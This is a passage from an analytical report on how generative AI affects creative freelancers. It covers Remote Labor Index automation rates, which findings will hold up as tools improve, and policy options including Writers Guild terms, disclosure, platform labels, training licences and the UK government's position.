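Most of the studies behind forecasts of job and income loss tested tools from 2022 to 2025, and the tools of late 2026 are far stronger. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly giving new models the same paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with real freelance projects in design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and code. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed the test. Its 240 projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They cost $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

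An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* took this as evidence that AI was struggling to automate remote work. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had automated 38 projects (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. With sampling error, the latest rate could be between about 11% and 21%, so the rise is far too large to be chance. Developers have released stronger models since July.

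Part of the improvement comes from a better setup. The newest agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit. This makes it hard to say how much the models themselves improved, but clients will get better setups too.

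The remaining failures are often visible to a professional. One brief asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another asked for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Fable 5's versions were much better than earlier models', but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept either as finished work. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

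When the researchers built an AI agent to grade the projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.25%. Forecasts that rely on AI graders could therefore overstate what the newest models can do by a factor of two or three.

The automation rate does not predict how many commissions will be lost. Clients can replace people before agents match them, since a café owner, for example, may accept a menu drawing that is worse than an illustrator's if it costs almost nothing. But replacing people can also cost more than it saves. If a client spent $150 on each attempt and one in six succeeded, each usable result would cost about $900, compared with an average project price of $600. Clients would avoid much of this cost by giving agents only the kinds of work they do well, and models may become cheaper to run.

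The projects also have fixed briefs, while real clients change their minds. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that progress on such tests should go along with real usefulness, but that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work. Most of the projects are probably larger than the jobs that have disappeared from marketplaces, since the average Upwork freelancer earned about $200 a month. That is why writers could lose small jobs in 2023, even though no agent at the time could have completed many of the 240 projects.

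### Which findings survive better tools

Findings that depend on a tool's limitations are likely to become outdated. For example, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers, but its later trial pointed towards a speed-up. Comic artists on Pixiv were protected by a generator's inability to draw a character consistently. Readers with creative writing degrees disliked prompted prose from 2024 models, and that finding may also become outdated.

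Findings that depend on how buyers behave or how creatives earn should last longer. Buyers have limited time and attention however good the pictures are, so more AI pictures will probably keep drawing bookmarks away from illustrators. An illustrator on a fixed fee still keeps the time she saves until rivals undercut her. These patterns can persist even as the size of the effects changes. Older estimates of work lost to AI are more likely to be too low than too high.

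Forecasts also depend on whether tools improve at a few tasks or at many. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that capabilities mostly improved gradually and broadly, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, a writer can't assume that a task is safe because a 2024 model did it badly. The study didn't cover pictures.

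The most useful check is whether an effect grew as the tools improved. The employment shortfall among young workers in exposed American occupations grew by about a quarter in the year to June 2026, and the loss of translation contracts on Upwork also deepened. Both grew much more slowly than the automation rate, which rose sixfold in about nine months. Companies need time to change their contracts and habits, and someone has to check what an agent delivers. This delay doesn't mean the losses will stay small, because clients could change quickly once agents deliver usable work most of the time.

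### What can be forecast

The evidence is good enough to forecast the direction of change for some kinds of work. Clients will probably buy less routine writing, translation and generic image work from freelancers than they would have without the tools. Several studies of different marketplaces have found this effect, at least for text, and the losses continue in the newest data.

The evidence also supports a rough order of losses, with standard text and translation losing work before specialised writing, and beginners before experienced people. The length of a job is a less reliable guide to risk. Marketplace losses were clear only for jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less, but agents' success on the 240 projects did not fall as the work got longer. Clients may have kept giving long jobs to people because those jobs were harder to supervise or mattered more, and better agents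 could change that.

Job posts fell within months of ChatGPT's release, while American artists' average earnings showed no clear effect through 2024. In illustration, a loss is therefore likely to appear in the number of small commissions before it appears in average income.

The findings don't settle what the percentage will be in a particular year. The automation rate rose by 13.3 points between October 2025 and July 2026. If it rises by the same number of points in the next nine months, it will reach about 29% in April 2027. If it multiplies by the same factor, it will reach 100%. An S-shaped curve, which slows as it nears the top, gives about 58%. All three projections fit the two results exactly, and turning any of them into an income forecast would also require assumptions about clients, prices and new demand.

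## What the findings can tell employers, platforms and governments

Employers, platforms and governments are writing rules for generative tools without knowing how large the losses to creatives will be. Some arguments for these rules concern fairness and others concern effects, and campaigners often make both at once. Whether a developer should ask an illustrator before training a model on her pictures is a question of fairness, and the answer doesn't depend on whether her income has since gone up or down. Studies can test effects, such as whether she loses commissions to the model. The remedies also differ, because a rule requiring consent wouldn't bring back a lost commission for a café menu if a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could still draw it.

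### Compulsory use and disclosure

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, has unusually detailed terms on AI. Its 2023 agreement stops studios from requiring writers to use generative tools, and writers who want to use them need the company's consent. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the guild can also challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI. The 2026 agreement runs until May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections, according to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*.

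The experiments give some support to letting experienced people choose whether to use generative tools. Designers with Midjourney took longer to finish their posters, and experts wrote worse advertisements when a language model drafted them. But those experiments used older tools, and METR's later trial suggests a speed-up for developers, so compulsory use probably reduces output less now than it did in 2024. No trial compared people ordered to use a tool with people free to refuse it. Reminder emails are a milder option for employers, and they helped get many more of Microsoft's developers to sign up for Copilot.

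Letting employees choose whether to use a tool also has a drawback, because people misjudge whether a tool makes them faster and an employee may refuse one that would help her. An employer who pays by the hour has a reasonable interest in how fast she works. An employee who objects to how developers trained the tool is raising a question of fairness, which findings about speed can't resolve.

The best-supported advice on disclosure is for contracts to name the tasks for which a freelancer may use AI. Hwang and colleagues found that clients and freelancers disagreed about whether brainstorming was a "minor" use, so a contract that allows minor uses could lead to a dispute. Their evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and doesn't show what people disclosed on real jobs. A disclosure rule puts honest freelancers at a disadvantage, because a client who learns about the AI may ask for a discount.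 Marketplaces could check how often this happens by comparing final prices on jobs with and without a disclosure.

Clients can also have a duty to disclose AI use. In 2023, studios promised to tell writers when material they give them contains AI-generated text, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. Illustrators could ask for the same promise, since many now receive AI pictures with their briefs. The illustration agency Jacky Winter went further in late 2024, adding a clause to its terms that bars clients from training AI on the work they buy, according to its column *Dear Jacky*. The agency's artists disagree about the tools, and the clause protects all of their work while letting each artist decide whether to use AI.

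### Fees, hours and first jobs

Clients had asked more than a third of the British illustrators surveyed to redraw AI pictures, and the guild's terms also suggest how to price that work. Under the 2023 agreement, AI-generated text doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. The 2026 agreement adds a minimum fee for "page-one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of a script. The minimum for a high-budget film is $57,500, more than for an ordinary rewrite. The rule doesn't mention AI, but fees for redrawing could likewise depend on how much of the picture the illustrator has to replace.

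Suppose a client offers £150 for a redrawing to the illustrator who charges £300 for 10 hours' work. She still earns £30 an hour if it takes 5 hours, but less than £19 if it takes 8. Rajpal's comparison with translation suggests that 8 hours is plausible, but only records of hours could confirm it. A high minimum fee could also lose her the job, because the client already has a picture and may print it as it is. Self-employed illustrators who agreed a minimum among themselves could breach competition law in many countries, whereas the guild bargains for employees.

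The evidence for timing work instead of asking people about it is much stronger, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. An employer can copy the trial by flipping a coin to decide whether each job uses AI, but a small employer will learn little from it. Suppose the standard deviation of job times is half the average, and that *n* jobs use AI and *n* don't. The standard error of the difference is then 0.5 × √(2/*n*) of the average time. As a rule of thumb, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 63% of the average time with 10 jobs of each kind and about 20% with 100 of each, so small studios would have to pool their records.

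Timing jobs can also hurt staff, because an employer who learns that a job now takes 6 hours instead of 10 can shorten the deadline. A third of the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed already faced shorter deadlines.

There is good evidence of a problem with entry-level work, but no study has tested a solution. Young people's employment in exposed American occupations has fallen well behind, and freelance posts for beginners have declined in some fields. Adobe reports that American postings for creative professionals rose over six months and describes the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". But Adobe sells the tools, and its two counts aren't strictly comparable, so its report is weak evidence that beginners need no help.

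Employers could reserve simple jobs for juniors, or have them do some work without generative tools. The students who used a coding agent understood their own programs less, which is a reason to include some unaided practice. However, newer staff gained most from Copilot, so denying them the tools altogether could hold them back. An agency that pays to train juniors may also lose them to a rival. A training levy on the whole industry would spread the cost, but firms that never cut junior hiring would pay it too. A large employer could test unaided practice by assigning it to a random half of its new recruits and comparing the two groups' work after a year.

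### Labels, separate pages and upload limits

Art sites already have very different rules. Newgrounds' Art Portal bans AI-generated art apart from minor disclosed uses, such as a background, while the marketplace Cubebrush accepts labelled AI work but hides it from search. Kim and colleagues, who found that AI pictures drew bookmarks away from illustrators on Pixiv, suggest labels, separate pages for AI-made work and limits on mass uploads.

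Pixiv introduced an AI label, search filters and separate rankings in October 2022, the month that NovelAI launched its image generator. New bookmarks on human-made illustrations still fell by about 30% over the next few months. The fall might have been larger without these measures, but they didn't prevent it. The stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied also required labels, and its sellers of non-AI pictures still lost sales. Labels may be worth having because viewers want to know what they are looking at. There is little evidence so far that labels protect income, but a platform could test this by hiding them from a random half of viewers.

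Labels first harm artists who admit to using AI while others keep quiet. They can also harm artists who draw by hand, because strict rules encourage accusations and people are poor at telling real pictures from generated ones. Separate pages for AI work mostly disadvantage artists who use AI for part of a picture, and could also hide the adopters who, according to Zhou and Lee, were producing some of the most novel work.

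Upload limits address the crowding directly. By Kim and colleagues' figures, if a limit halved the number of AI pictures and viewers bookmarked as many pictures as before, human-made illustrations would get about 11% more bookmarks, recovering about a quarter of the 30% fall. The limit would have to be low, because newcomers who used AI averaged only about 15 pictures a month. A limit that low for everyone would also restrict some of Pixiv's busiest established illustrators. Limiting only labelled AI work would spare them, but it would reward people who left off the label.

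The case against limits is stronger for books, because readers as a group probably gained from the extra titles, though by less than Reimers and Waldfogel estimate. Some working writers benefit too. A romance novelist told the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects secondary royalties for writers, that she has to publish a novel a month to support her family and that AI has kept her business going. A strict limit would protect slower authors partly at her expense, and the studies can't show whose income matters more.

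### The creators' campaign

In January 2026, the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers and two organisations for musicians and actors demanded new rules for AI developers. *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes their framework, called CLEAR. Developers would have to get creators' consent, pay them, and build datasets only from lawfully licensed work. They would also have to disclose their training data and give creators simple tools to check whether it includes their work. Licences would differ by sector, perhaps with legal minimum standards so that intermediaries couldn't keep most of the money.

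These demands concern how developers get their training material. Meeting all of them would not stop an art director from using a properly licensed generator instead of an illustrator.

The campaign's evidence on consent is weaker than its argument. Wiggin cites the report's figure that 99% of some 10,000 creators say developers scraped their work without consent. These creators didn't all answer the same survey. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers described the report as "a gathering of the surveys" from several years, according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). When ALCS surveyed writers in 2024, only 8% said that, to their knowledge, developers had trained models on their work, and 77% didn't know. Many of the 99% may be right, but most have no way to check. This is the best argument for disclosure, because creators can't enforce consent or payment without it.

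### What writers would license

The ALCS survey published as *A Brave New World?* received 13,574 responses between June and August 2024. Among respondents, 91% thought developers should ask permission, and 96% would want payment even without credit. Support was lower for more specific questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Unsure or it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you join a collective scheme if ALCS secured payment for AI training? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
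| Would you support a licence for using works in prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Would you support a licence for training AI? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

At least a third of respondents said yes to the first question but not to the third. Some may dislike training but want the money if it happens anyway, so the 81% is a poor measure of consent. In addition, 72% expected to be able to opt out. ALCS, which would manage the licence, also wrote the questions.

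Writing wasn't the main occupation of more than half of the respondents, 31% were academics, and 43% were 65 or older, so they weren't typical working writers. Only 9% had knowingly used AI in their writing. In a 2025 survey reported in Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), nearly all writers who didn't use AI worried about training on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users. A rule that suits non-users may therefore not suit advanced users.

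### Payment for training

Some evidence suggests that training AI on creators' work without their consent not only upsets them but also leads them to share less. After a stock-photo site released photographers' pictures for AI research, those photographers uploaded much less. If many creators responded this way, the public would see less new work, but the study didn't show whether asking or paying the photographers first would have kept them uploading.

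Paying creators for training data would probably replace only a small part of their lost income. A hypothetical fee of £20 million a year, shared equally among the 80,000 creators the five organisations represent, would give each £250. That is at most a tenth of the median yearly loss among British illustrators who could estimate their losses from AI. The illustrators who lose most may not be those whose pictures developers want. In one theoretical model, paying creators for training data increases displacement.

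Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tended to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers and news organisations. The agency has worked with ALCS and a publishers' body on a collective licence, which publishers can now opt in to, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. Dederding said the licence would cover only text, which leaves out illustrators. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, describes such voluntary schemes as useful but insufficient, and notes that they remain rare in the EU.

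The Writers Guild's new agreement requires less than the British campaign is asking for. Studios must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative system. The guild can then request a discussion, including about pay, but it can't insist on payment under that clause.

### The British government's position

The UK government first preferred a copyright exception that would let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation rejected this, although many repeated template letters. The government dropped that preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) without choosing a replacement. It proposed to leave the licensing market alone and to develop best practice with industry on labelling and on disclosing training data.

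It also said that evidence about copyright's effect on AI development in the UK was "limited and uncertain". Studies of creators' income can't fill that gap, because they don't measure where developers would train their models. A strict British copyright rule might do little for British creators if developers train abroad, as the government thinks most will.

In August, the UK government replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, that it was considering a legal duty to disclose training data. It also promised a working group for smaller creative organisations, but said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the change would work. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister that it was unclear which department was responsible. In the letter,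 *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether the labelling taskforce still expected to publish an interim report that autumn.

Courts may change the law before governments do. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty Images, which lost in the High Court last year, asked the Court of Appeal in November to find Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK. As the title suggests, a ruling won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright.

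Britain has no legal requirement to label AI-generated content, while the EU's AI Act has rules on marking it. Respondents to the British consultation broadly supported labels for work made wholly by AI and wanted a more flexible approach to work made with its help. Much illustration and design is now made with AI's help, and labels for this kind of work are the hardest to define or check.

### Support for freelancers and better statistics

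Income support would address lost earnings more directly than copyright reform. Paying only for losses caused by AI would be unworkable, because most freelancers can't tell why a client stopped hiring them. Support for any sharp fall in self-employed income would avoid that problem, but it would also go to people whose trade had declined for other reasons, and the survey estimates are too rough to predict the cost.

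There is little evidence that retraining helps. The freelancers who moved towards programming and kept their earnings may have been unusually adaptable, and programming is a riskier choice now that young developers' prospects have worsened too. If a retraining scheme had more applicants than places, the government could test the scheme by allocating places by lottery and comparing the earnings of those who got a place with those who didn't a year later.

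The culture department, DCMS, has offered self-employed creatives advice. *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026), published in November, explains copyright and other rights. Knowing these rights may help an illustrator negotiate, but it can't help when a client no longer needs to commission the work.

The strongest proposal for government is to collect better statistics, because every other policy depends on knowing who is losing income. Neither the department's employment series nor payroll data can reliably show this for freelancers. Tax records already include self-employed earnings, so statisticians could use them to follow the same illustrators and translators for years without relying on survey responses. They would need a reliable record of each person's trade and strict protection for the data. Creators can fairly object that this would take years, and that developers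 would keep training on their work under the present rules while the government waits for results.
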